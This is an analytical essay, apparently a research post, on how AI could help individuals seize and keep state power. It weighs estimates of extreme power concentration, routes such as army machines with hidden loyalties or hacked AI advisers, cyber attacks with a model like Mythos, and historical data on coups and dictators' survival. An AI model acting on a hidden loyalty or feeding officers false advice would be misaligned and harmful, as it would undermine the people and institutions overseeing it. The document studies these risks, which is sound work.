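The most explicit estimates come from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post written for Forethought's newsletter and shared on LessWrong by the user nonplus (2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Most of this risk involves a head of government, while routes led by the heads of AI companies account for about 8 percentage points.

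Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the overall risk from this source is about 11.5%, plus any risk from futures where either one fails.

All of nonplus's numbers come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's beliefs consistent without adding evidence for them. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate, and the post describes its ranges as wide.

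Small changes in judgement can make a large difference when a model multiplies several guesses. Suppose a company needed to gain a large enough lead, then keep its plans hidden, and finally defeat the government's response. With invented chances of 50%, 40% and 40% for these steps, the chance of all three happening is 8%. Raising each guess by ten percentage points gives 15%, and lowering each by ten points gives under 4%. A reader could accept every step of the reasoning and still reasonably arrive at half or double the original figure.

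The figure for a company is lower because, according to nonplus, its main obstacle is its own government, which could notice the threat and intervene, for example by arresting executives or cutting the power to data centres. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers it "strikingly plausible" that a single company's economy could outgrow everyone else's, though less likely than one country doing so. These views are compatible, because a company could become immensely rich and still be subject to its government's police. The main challenge to the low estimate is Cotra's dependence argument, that a government relying on the company for its own defence might not dare to shut it down.

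The 23% is also not an estimate of how often AI would help someone seize a state. One of the two most likely routes in the post is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Its ruler might already have held power for years and would not need to seize it again at home. The other route is a seizure in the ordinary sense, in which a democratic head of government works with a leading AI company. The leader has lawful command of the army and could hold off the authorities that would otherwise stop the company, while the company has the AI the leader lacks. On this estimate, one of the most likely ways to take power still depends on a human accomplice, although perhaps only one or two.

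### How much of the army must be automated

The routes differ greatly in how much military automation they need, and in who could still stop them.

| Route | Military automation needed first | People who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Army machines openly loyal to a leader | Enough machines to hold the capital | Those who fund and approve the machines; human units that resist |
| Army machines with a hidden loyalty | Enough machines from the same source | Inspectors; human units that resist |
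| Hacking the army's machines | Wide deployment, probably with shared flaws | Those who defend the systems; crews of offline weapons |
| Secret build-out of a new force | None in the state's army | Officials who notice the factories or the spending |
| Military coup with AI planning or false advice | None | The soldiers who must carry it out; generals who deny the claims |
| Executive coup with AI help | None | Courts, legislators, voters and officials |

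The most extreme conclusion is that one person could take a state regardless of what any of its soldiers thought or did. Only that conclusion requires a fully automated army, or a private force able to defeat the existing one. With a partly automated army, the plotter would not need soldiers to join, but would still need most of them to stay out.

Even partial automation could matter a great deal in an established democracy. Plotters there find it hard to recruit their first few allies, and a few battalions of obedient machines would replace those allies. The machines would add less in a country where coups are common, because a disaffected colonel there can already find willing comrades.

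An executive coup does not depend on military automation. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences while leaving allies alone, and could use better legal and political advice to weaken the courts through a series of lawful-looking steps. Steckler's guarded hangars and crewed helicopters would not prevent this. The president would still have to win elections or avoid them, and might eventually need armed people to enforce an order that a court had forbidden. By then, though, the soldiers could be given an order that the president's own appointees on the court had declared legal.

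## Speed, cyber attack and the removal of leaders

Unlike a president who weakens the courts over several years, plotters without lawful authority usually have to act quickly, because most of the army may oppose them and needs only time to organise. Loyal officers have to learn what is happening, reach one another and agree on a plan before they can act together. AI might let plotters act before the defenders have done this, cut the defenders off from one another, or remove the leader they would rally around.

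### How long a false claim has to last

In the earlier worked example, plotters with a tenth of an army falsely announced that the whole high command had joined them. Officers gave the claim an even chance of being true, and would join once they thought it more than 62.5% likely. If the claim was false, there was a 50% chance that a loyal general would deny it within an hour.

Suppose that chance stays the same from one hour to the next. A false claim then has a 60% chance of going unanswered for 44 minutes. By Bayes' rule, officers who have heard no denial for that long put the chance that the claim is true at

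0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625,

and they begin to join. The plotters therefore have a 60% chance of success.

The plotters' faster planning does not shorten the 44 minutes, because officers spend that time waiting to see whether anybody objects. Speed helps if it catches the generals unprepared. If surprise doubles the time the generals need to respond, and the other officers do not realise this, the claim has a 77% chance of lasting long enough. If the other officers do realise it, they will wait twice as long before believing the claim, and the chance falls back to 60%.

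The same reasoning applies to an attack on communications. If nobody knew that the generals had been cut off, their silence would seem to confirm the claim. But officers who knew about the attack would learn nothing from the silence and would stay out. An army can therefore partly protect itself by teaching officers to doubt any announcement that follows a sudden loss of contact.

### When defenders are equally fast

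If AI also helped loyal generals respond four times as fast, and officers knew it, 11 minutes of silence would be as convincing as 44 minutes had been, so the plotters' chance of success would still be 60%. Plotters therefore gain an advantage in speed only if their systems are better than the defenders'.

Even when both sides have equal AI systems, however, AI can change which side finishes first, because it cannot speed up every task. Suppose plotters need four hours to secure a capital, including one hour to move troops, and defenders need four hours of messages and decisions to organise a response. If AI makes everything except the troop movements four times as fast, the plotters need an hour and 45 minutes and the defenders only an hour. But some of the defenders' work may be slow too, because a court has to meet or a commander insists on hearing an order from a person. If two of the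 defenders' four hours cannot be shortened, they need two and a half hours, and the plotters finish first.

Recent wars give some evidence of which tasks AI speeds up. The American admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ on operations against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, while people still decided when to shoot. Craig Jones, who studies law and war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI had vastly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. Sifting data would be useful to both sides in a coup, but neither account is about persuading hesitant officers to obey a new ruler, which is a different kind of work.

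AI could also make officers doubt what they hear. If anyone can forge a general's voice, officers may distrust a genuine denial as much as a false announcement, and many would probably stay in barracks until they knew more. That would hurt plotters who need recruits but help those who already control enough machines and only need everyone else to stay out of the fight.

### Whether a few hackers could be enough

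In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. The model prompted a new argument about coups. Attacking important computer systems used to require a team of specialists, but a handful of people with such a model might manage it. They could cause disruption when the state was already divided, such as during a disputed election, and leave their allies to take advantage of it, without having to defeat the army. Other developers would probably soon have similar models, and eventually anyone might be able to download one.

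A smaller group is also more likely to keep the plot secret. If each recruit has a 2% chance of reporting it, as assumed earlier, needing five specialists instead of 20 would raise the chance of secrecy from 67% to 90%.

Defenders can use the same models to repair flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic gave early access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave defenders a head start, but a private company decided who received it. In a political crisis, a faction might try to pressure or infiltrate a company with that power.

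The argument is convincing about disruption but much less so about seizing power. A ruler needs people to collect taxes, patrol streets and carry out orders, and a cyber attack mostly stops people from doing things. In 2022 a criminal group called Conti crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and announced that it meant to overthrow the government. Conti could lock officials out of their computers but had no way to make them work for it. The president declared a national emergency and stayed in office.

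A cyber attack would be more useful to someone who already had authority over others. A general might need units loyal to the government to be out of contact for a few hours, and a president might use the emergency to justify extraordinary powers. Only an attack that took control of widely deployed autonomous weapons would give the hackers a force of their own.

The war against Iran opened on 28 February 2026 with both cyber attacks and air strikes. NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, America's most senior officer, as saying that space and cyber operations had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively". Israel also hacked a popular prayer app to send Iranian soldiers messages urging them to defect. Israeli aircraft killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran nevertheless formed an interim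 leadership council and struck back at Israel and at American bases. IEP Bocconi's *Decapitation Without Collapse* infers from this that Iran's command structures were intact. This is only partial evidence about coups, because a domestic plotter could offer officers a new ruler they might accept, and the foreign attackers did not.

### What happens to organisations that lose their leaders

*Decapitation* is the killing, capture or disabling of top leaders. Most research on it concerns terrorist and rebel groups, because states have attacked the leaders of these groups often enough to allow comparisons. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. By 2008, 93 of the 131 groups whose leader a state killed or captured had ended (71%), compared with 44 of the other 76 (58%).

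This simple comparison probably understates the effect, since a group that survives for decades has more time to lose a leader. Price therefore compared hazard rates and found that groups were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end if they had lost a leader, depending on how long the effect was assumed to last. But only 40 of the 131 groups ended within two years.

The age of the group mattered a great deal. In one of Price's models, losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by

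e^(2.17 − 0.073*t*),

where *t* is the time in years. The multiplier starts at about 8.8 and falls to 4.2 after ten years. After twenty it is about 2, but Price thought that by then there might be no effect at all.

Jenna Jordan, another scholar of terrorism, was more pessimistic about the tactic. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, Jordan found that removing leaders did not make a group more likely to collapse than usual, and that groups that kept their leaders were more likely to collapse than groups that lost them. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since Jordan tested whether a group ended within two years of losing its leader, while Price followed groups for much longer.

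Jordan and Price both found that older groups are more likely to survive the loss of a leader. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), Jordan attributed this to bureaucracy, which makes the line of succession clear, and to support from the surrounding community. Hamas has both, and its leadership had survived 81 attempts to target it, according to an NDU Press review of Jordan's book (2023). Jordan also expected larger groups to be more resilient, but Price found that size made no significant difference.

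Another difficulty is that leaders may be easier to catch when their group is already failing. One answer is to compare successful attacks with unsuccessful ones, since the difference is often luck. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, did this for rebellions and found that campaigns against them were more likely to end quickly when governments succeeded in removing a leader. Price checked for the same problem by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as others, although the evidence was weaker.

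Assassinations of national leaders bear more directly on seizing a state. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassinations with failed attempts. They found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, according to NBER's summary of their work, *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008). Assassinations of democratic leaders produced no substantial change in institutions.

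Neither result is encouraging for a would-be dictator. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* attributes the resilience of democracies to shared authority and routine succession. Its example is Athens, whose democracy survived the death of its leading statesman, Pericles, in 429 BC.

Removing a leader should also generally be less likely to destroy a state than a terrorist group. Price argued that terrorist groups are vulnerable because they are violent, secretive and held together by shared values, which makes their leaders hard to replace. A state usually has a deputy, a payroll and a procedure for choosing the next leader, and most states are well over twenty years old.

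### Venezuela after Maduro

American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president with a 180-day mandate. MercoPress's *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that nobody knew what would follow when the mandate ran out on 3 July.

Rodríguez used those months to consolidate her power. Runrun.es' *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026) counted more than 50 appointments of ministers, deputy ministers and other officials. In October, The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed Rodríguez and the generals among those in power. In November, Rodríguez told The New Yorker that she had never wanted to take part in elections, according to Runrun.es' *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones» y otras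 revelaciones de Delcy Rodríguez* (2026).

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Limits of Leadership Decapitation* attributes the regime's survival to the number of people who shared in running it. Military commanders, intelligence services, politicians and criminal financial networks had come to depend on one another, and the raid removed only the person at the top. It changed who led the regime and how the regime dealt with Washington, but the regime's members still ran the state.

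### Iran after Khamenei

Israel's campaign against Iran's leaders went much further. By the end of March, the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior officials killed since the strike on Khamenei. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), those killed were often replaced by more militant subordinates, and no street protests followed. Senior Israeli officials described the regime as battered but stable.

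In early March Israel destroyed a building used by the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who select the supreme leader, but this did not stop them from choosing a successor. The members had met online, and they appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba about a week after his father's death.

Mojtaba Khamenei, who was injured in the strike, did not appear in public. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he missed the main funeral ceremonies in July and did not send even a written message. Accounts differ on how much power he had. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes decisions made by a group of military, clerical and civilian figures. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli researcher quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran's new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (2026),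 thought that Mojtaba Khamenei made the strategic decisions and that the group answered to him.

In Iran, power went to people who already commanded armed men. In *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, Vatanka (2026) considered the growing power of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the regime's elite military force, more important than the succession. By July, former Guard commanders held many leading posts, while civilians such as President Masoud Pezeshkian had lost influence.

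### What AI contributed to the two operations

The evidence for AI's role is stronger for Iran than for Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American military used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture Maduro. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and its report did not indicate what Claude did or whether the raid would have gone differently without it.

Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a new, classified AI platform searched large amounts of intercepted data for clues to the movements of Iran's leaders. They called it one of the most important advances in espionage of the past decade. They also credited human spies, years of hacking and mistakes by the targets. Israel had been monitoring meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year, and the group met above ground in central Tehran when war was plainly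 close.

*Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, a Washington Post report carried in The News, describes a wider American use of AI. Sources told the Post that Maven, a military data system that included Claude, suggested and prioritized targets as American forces struck 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that the exact role of such tools was unclear.

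AI therefore probably helped Israel find Iranian leaders, though nobody outside the operation can say how much. These accounts contain no sign that it helped anyone choose, install or win acceptance for a new ruler in either country.

### Why a vacancy is not enough

A seizure succeeds only if other people accept the person who replaces the leader. The chance of success is the chance of removing the leader multiplied by the chance that others then accept the plotter. If AI raised the chance of removal from 20% to 80%, the chance of success would rise from 1% to 4% for an outsider with a 5% chance of acceptance, and from 10% to 40% for a vice-president or guard commander with a 50% chance of acceptance. The outsider's chance of success could never exceed 5%, however good the AI became at finding leaders.

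Better tools for removing leaders are therefore most dangerous when insiders have them. In Caracas the vice-president took over, in Tehran the late leader's son did, and senior commanders kept or increased their influence. A domestic rival who already held such a position could gain far more from a vacancy than a group of hackers.

A plotter might try to avoid the need for acceptance by leaving the successor in office and threatening to remove them too. Phenomenal World (2026) describes a similar American policy of "regime management", in which the United States removes the person at the top, keeps the bureaucracy, and then uses sanctions relief and recognition to make the new leaders cooperate. In IEP Bocconi's account, Venezuela's rulers gave Washington access to oil in return for political survival. But a small group with good AI would have neither the United States' enormous military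 nor its control over sanctions. The same approach worked much less well in Iran, where the new leaders were often more hostile than those they replaced.

AI would allow a plotter who removed a leader to seize power as well if it made other people's acceptance unnecessary or could reliably produce it. Acceptance matters because, as Forethought points out, even dictators today depend on other people. If obedient machines had replaced most of those people, a plotter who removed the leader and took control of the machines would control both the means of force and the administration. Human officers could object, but they would have few people to command.

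AI could also get people to accept a seizure of power, as in Forethought's scenario where most officers rely on an AI adviser that has been hacked. But even if the head of state were killed, some generals could still publicly contradict the adviser.

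## How long seized power has lasted and how it was lost

A plotter who wins the army's acceptance still has to keep it, and most have kept it for only a few years. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, Zhu followed 154 leaders who came to power through coups after the Second World War, either by leading the coup or by benefiting from it, and who stayed for at least six months. They lasted 6.6 years on average, but a few very long reigns raise that figure, and the typical ruler lasted roughly four years.

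### How long coup rulers stayed

Zhu's counts show how quickly the group shrank. They also include 60 leaders who used unconstitutional means to stay in office past their legal terms, a form of executive coup.

| Years in power | Rulers installed by a coup | Rulers who overstayed their terms |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 154 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 (40%) | 41 (68%) |
| 10 | 32 (21%) | 19 (32%) |
| 15 | 19 (12%) | 11 (18%) |
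| 20 | 14 (9%) | 9 (15%) |
| 30 | 3 (2%) | 2 (3%) |

The counts fall when a ruler leaves for any reason, including death. They also fall when the data end while a ruler is still in power, so the true chances of lasting were slightly better than the table suggests.

Rulers who overstayed lasted 9.4 years on average, counted from the date their legal terms would have ended (2008 for Vladimir Putin). Attempts to overstay also succeeded more often than ordinary coups, with 64 of 83 succeeding between 1945 and 2023. Zhu points out that these leaders already hold office and can keep most of the existing officials and institutions, while the winner of a coup has to build a new balance of power among rivals. Comparing how long the two groups lasted slightly overstates the overstayers' durability, because they had already survived at least one term when the count began, and new rulers are the most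 likely to fall.

*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024), an earlier draft, used Archigos, a dataset that records when and how national leaders entered and left office. Of the 308 leaders who entered irregularly between 1945 and 2015, 158 (51%) also left irregularly, compared with 14.5% of the 1,472 who entered by regular means. In that draft, rulers installed by a coup were 2.4 times as likely to be ousted at any given time as rulers who overstayed.

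The gap was no longer statistically significant once the thesis controlled for regime type and other conditions. Zhu concludes that regime type matters more than how the ruler gained power. But coups often create military regimes, so comparing coup rulers only with others in the same type of regime leaves out part of the effect of taking power by coup. The figures fit the view that coups lead to short reigns largely because they tend to produce fragile kinds of government.

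### Why party regimes have outlasted military ones

The standard figures on regimes come from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which records 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It identifies a regime by the rules that decide which group its leaders come from and who can influence them.

The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years both for military regimes, in which officers can constrain their leader, and for personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments. Monarchies and regimes run by a dominant party typically lasted more than twice as long as either.

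Leaders generally fell more often than their regimes. In military dictatorships, between 16% and 20% of leaders were ousted each year, depending on the dataset, while about 13% of regimes ended. In monarchies, about 5% of leaders were ousted each year and about 2% of regimes ended. Personalist leaders and their regimes fell at similar rates, because such a regime seldom survives its founder. Across all types, the regime survived its dictator's fall about half the time.

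Military rulers are insecure because the people best able to remove them are close colleagues with troops of their own. Officers also have a career to return to. When an economy fails or protests spread, many officers would rather negotiate a return to barracks than risk splitting the army. Military regimes have ended by negotiation or election more often than by force.

Personalist rulers have much more to fear from losing power than other dictators do. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of them faced exile, prison or death afterwards, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of personalist leaders escaped all three, compared with 63% of military leaders and 80% of party leaders. Personalist leaders had no professional army or strong party to protect them once they were out of power. This helps to explain why they seldom negotiated,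 and why force played a part in more than 80% of their regimes' falls.

A ruling party can make a dictator's promises more believable. Magaloni argues in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* that dictators have to share power with their allies to survive, but the allies have reason to doubt that the sharing will last. If loyalty offers no protection against later abuse, an ambitious minister may do better by plotting. A party that controls promotions gives that minister a reason to wait for one instead.

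Milan Svolik, a political scientist who studies dictatorships, argues that secrecy makes a leader's allies nervous. If a ruling committee meets regularly under known rules, its members can see whether the leader is taking more than the agreed share of power. They are then less likely to launch a coup over a misunderstanding, and the leader finds it harder to cheat them unnoticed.

Party regimes may also have lasted long for other reasons. A movement able to build a party across a whole country was probably unusually strong to begin with, so a colonel who founded a party after a coup could not count on lasting as long.

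### How the danger changes over a reign

The longer rulers have been in office, the less likely they are to leave it in a given year. In Zhu's table, the number of coup-installed rulers fell by an average of 17% a year over the first five years, 12% over the next five, 10% over the five after that and 6% between years 15 and 20. Only 14 rulers were left by then, too few to give a reliable rate for later years.

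Using Svolik's data for 1946 to 2008, McGovern (2016) found in *Dictators Who Dominate* that dictators as a whole had a median tenure of 3.5 years and a mean of 7.2. About one in ten lasted 20 years. Of 149 who took office from 1990 onwards, 40 lasted less than a year.

Coups also accounted for a smaller share of departures the longer rulers had been in power. They caused 78% of departures in the first five years, 74% in the next five, 52% in years 11 to 15, and 12% among rulers who left after 25 to 30 years. By then, natural deaths had become much more common.

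One explanation is that rulers make themselves safer. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) argues that a dictator's allies can prevent a grab for power only by threatening rebellion. Because they are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed, they may let a small grab pass, which leaves the dictator stronger the next time. After several such grabs, the allies may no longer be able to threaten the dictator, whom Svolik then calls an established autocrat. Stalin, for example, went from being one leader among several to having unlimited power over Soviet officials.

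McGovern explains why purges might have this effect. Conspirators need people who can vouch for one another, so when a ruler disgraces a well-connected minister, the plotters lose both the minister and the friends only the minister could have brought in. The purge may provoke a coup in the short run, but if the ruler survives, the ruler's allies find it harder to conspire.

The other explanation is that weak rulers fall early, so those who remain are mostly strong. Suppose that half of all new rulers have a 30% chance of falling each year, the other half have a 5% chance, and neither chance ever changes. The average chance of falling starts at 17.5% a year. After five years most of the weak rulers have gone, and the average among those who remain is about 9.5%. After ten years it is about 6%, roughly two thirds lower than at the start, even though no individual ruler has become safer.

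The risk of losing power falls the longer rulers stay in office, but this alone cannot show whether they become safer by breaking up their allies' networks or whether the survivors were strong from the start. McGovern criticises Svolik for using time in office as a measure of a dictator's power, because this comes close to explaining long reigns by their length. If breaking up networks makes rulers safer, AI tools that speed up this work could help many more of them survive the dangerous early years. If the survivors were strong from the start, AI would have to make up for weaknesses that purges never fixed.

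### Who removed them

Svolik counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, leaving out interim leaders. The cause was clear in 303 cases.

| Cause of the fall | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

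Svolik calls every removal of a ruler by insiders a coup, even if no soldier took part. The insiders might belong to the ruler's inner circle, the government or the security forces. The category includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the officers' coup against Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana.

The two-thirds figure for removals by insiders leaves out dictators who lost power through natural death, elections, hereditary succession or a vote by a ruling body. McGovern reports that roughly two thirds of the dictators in the same data left by non-constitutional means, so insiders removed about 45% of the total. Zhu cites a lower figure from Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein, who found that coups caused about a third of all leaders' exits in autocracies.

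Each fall also has only one recorded cause, although several often worked together. The revolt against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spread from Timișoara to Bucharest in December 1989, and he fell after the army refused to keep using force against the protesters. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* reports that protest campaigns can bring down regimes, but usually only if the military permits it. Disobedient enforcers therefore contributed to more falls than the 68% suggests.

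The public can also contribute to a removal by insiders. In Ghana, Acheampong's fellow officers forced him out only after strikes and protests had made him a liability. A ruler who replaced those officers with obedient machines would still have faced a failing economy and striking doctors. If AI ended only removals by insiders, about a third of the forced falls in Svolik's count would remain.

Safety from coups has given some autocrats long reigns, but those reigns still ended in other ways. Svolik's examples of established autocrats, whose allies no longer threatened them, are Saddam Hussein, whom a foreign invasion removed; Muammar Gaddafi, who fell to an uprising after ruling Libya for 42 years; and Stalin, who died after a stroke.

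### Whether revolts are replacing coups

Revolts became a more common way for dictators to lose power in the early 2010s. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that a quarter of the autocrats who left office between 2010 and 2012 did so during a mass revolt. Those years included the Arab Spring, when protests helped end the rule of Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt, so they are a poor guide to a normal decade. Even with the increase, revolts were less common than removals by insiders, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*.

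A longer record gives little reason to expect a steady trend. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016, including democracies. Breakdowns came in waves. Most often, regimes ended through coups or through transformations guided by the people already in power. Those transformations include both executive coups and reforms that lead to democracy.

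Elections have become more likely to follow a dictatorship since the Cold War, but one dictator still often replaces another. According to Lawfare, only 20% of autocrats' exits between 1950 and 2012 led to democracy. A new wave of coups began in 2020 after a quiet period.

### The rulers who came in after 2020

In Mali, Colonel Assimi Goïta helped overthrow the elected president in August 2020. In May 2021 he removed the interim president, Bah N'Daw, who had been in office for eight months. Goïta was still in power five and a half years later, when he met his military chiefs as head of state and supreme commander on 24 November 2026, as Hessoun (2026) reported in *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires*.

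In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022 and held it for eight months, until Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew him. The country has since formed a confederation with Mali and Niger. Ministers from all three met in Burkina Faso's capital in November 2026 to prepare for a leaders' session, according to The Rio Times' *Mali, Burkina, Niger Ministers Review Plan* (2026).

General Abdourahamane Tiani, who took power in Niger in July 2023, was also still in office when he received Goïta on 5 November 2026, according to *GOÏTA parmi nous*, an editorial in Le Sahel (Alou, 2026). In Guinea-Bissau, the officers who seized power in November 2025 were still ruling a year later. *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (Ndong, 2026) reported that they had postponed the promised elections indefinitely and were stepping up repression.

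Some coup leaders outside the Sahel have used elections to stay in power. Brice Oligui Nguema of Gabon and Mamadi Doumbouya of Guinea both won presidential elections in 2025. If either leaves at the end of a term, a dataset may classify his exit as regular even though he took power by force.

Goïta has already outlasted the typical coup ruler, while Tiani has not yet reached four years. Tiani survived a coup attempt from within his own army in August 2026, which Russian forces helped to defeat. Jihadists and separatists in Mali launched an offensive on 25 April 2026 that struck at the centre of Goïta's government. Africa Intelligence's *Iyad ag Ghali's coalition and Goïta brace for a decisive showdown* (2026) reported that Goïta was still counting on a military solution, with more support from Moscow.

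Foreign troops give a ruler some armed protection that does not depend on local officers' loyalty, and obedient machines might do the same. But Moscow can withdraw its soldiers or demand more in return. Their presence also did not stop part of Niger's army from rebelling.

### Whether keeping power was the harder problem

About half of all coup attempts succeed, but only one in eleven rulers installed by a coup lasted 20 years. Keeping power therefore seems harder than taking it.

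| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Coup attempts, 1950–2023 | 491 |
| Successful coups | 245 |
| Coup-installed rulers who lasted six months | 154 |
| Still in power after five years | 61 |
| Still in power after 20 years | 14 |

The attempts come from Powell and Thyne's dataset and the rulers from Zhu's, so the two match only approximately. Half of the attempts failed at once or within a week. Of the rulers who survived that week, half lost power within about four years. The daily risk was far higher during the seizure than afterwards, but the smaller risks added up, and the odds of keeping power for 20 years were much worse than the odds of seizing it.

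The averages may make keeping seized power look easier than it was, because they leave out the 91 successful coups missing from Zhu's group. Some of these put a caretaker in office for a few months, and others produced rulers who soon fell to another coup. A few may be missing only because the datasets cover different countries or count a repeated coup by the same person differently. If all 91 had produced rulers who lost power almost immediately, the average stay would drop from 6.6 years to a little over four, and the share of rulers who lasted five years would drop from 40% to 25%.

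The 50% success rate overstates a would-be ruler's chance of seizing power, because it leaves out everyone who was caught early or never tried. If, for illustration, nine would-be rulers gave up or were caught for every one who made an attempt, the chance of seizing power would be 5%, lower than a successful ruler's chance of keeping it for 20 years. Nobody knows the real ratio, so we cannot tell from the record whether seizing power or keeping it is harder for someone who wants to rule but has not yet made an attempt.

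The countries in the data are also unusual. More than a third of all coups since 1950 took place in the ten countries with the most attempts. Where one colonel can easily seize power, the next usually can too. Someone who seized a rich and long-established democracy would have overcome much greater obstacles, and might then have a more capable state with which to resist rivals. Zhu found that each additional $10,000 of income per person was associated with about a 4% lower hazard of losing power. The effect is small, and hardly any of the coup rulers in the data governed a rich democracy.

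Studying only completed reigns tends to exaggerate how quickly dictators fall, because it leaves out the most durable rulers, who are still in power. In McGovern's group of dictators who took office from 1990 onwards, the average tenure up to 2014 was 6.2 years, but only 4.0 years among those who had already lost power.

How long a regime lasted depends on where researchers place its end. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single monarchy. Djuve and colleagues divide the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, and count the weeks after the Shah fled in 1979 separately. Over the years and countries that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. Dividing the same history into nearly twice as many periods makes the average period about half as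 long. Djuve and colleagues argue that leaving out short transitional regimes makes regimes look more durable than they are.

Historically, it has been much harder for any particular person to keep seized power than for a country to remain without democracy. The fall of a dictator may therefore change little for the people they ruled. The average dictator in the Archigos dataset lasted about seven years before being ousted, and the median regime lasted 14. But the median unbroken period of authoritarian rule was 28 years by one common measure and 23 by another, because new dictatorships so often replaced old ones.

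### Regimes that lasted 70 years without AI

A few autocratic regimes have lasted more than 70 years without help from AI. The Communist Party ruled Russia and then the Soviet Union from 1917 to 1991. The Institutional Revolutionary Party and its predecessors governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and the Chinese Communist Party has ruled mainland China since 1949.

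A regime's chance of lasting this long depends heavily on its yearly risk of ending. At the 2% rate that Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies, a regime would have about a 24% chance of lasting 70 years. At the 13% rate they found for military regimes, the chance would be about one in 17,000. Luck may also have helped any long-lived regime. If many regimes faced the same 2% risk, about a quarter would reach 70 years even if they were no better run than the rest.

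In these four cases, informers, party discipline and control of careers were enough to keep a regime in power for a human lifetime, which makes it harder to show that AI would add much. In each country, however, power passed through several leaders, and even the longest individual reigns in Svolik's data, such as Fidel Castro's in Cuba, lasted only about 50 years. The coup rulers in Zhu's group had a much weaker hold on power, so a technology that made a new military ruler merely as secure as an ordinary party boss would already be a large change.

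## Replacing the officials and soldiers a ruler depends on

Svolik attributes about two thirds of the forced removals of dictators to regime insiders. But a ruler needs insiders to command the troops, collect taxes and arrest opponents. The *enforcers* are the soldiers, police, officials and technicians whose obedience a ruler needs. The main argument that AI would help rulers keep power is that machines could do the enforcers' work without trying to replace the ruler.

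### What rulers pay for loyalty

Selectorate theory explains why people stay loyal even to a ruler they dislike. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone who could help choose the ruler. The *winning coalition* is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be millions of party members and the coalition a few thousand senior officials and officers.

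A supporter who helps a challenger takes a risk, because the challenger may later choose different supporters. The risk is greatest when the coalition is a small part of the selectorate, since the new ruler then has many others to pick from.

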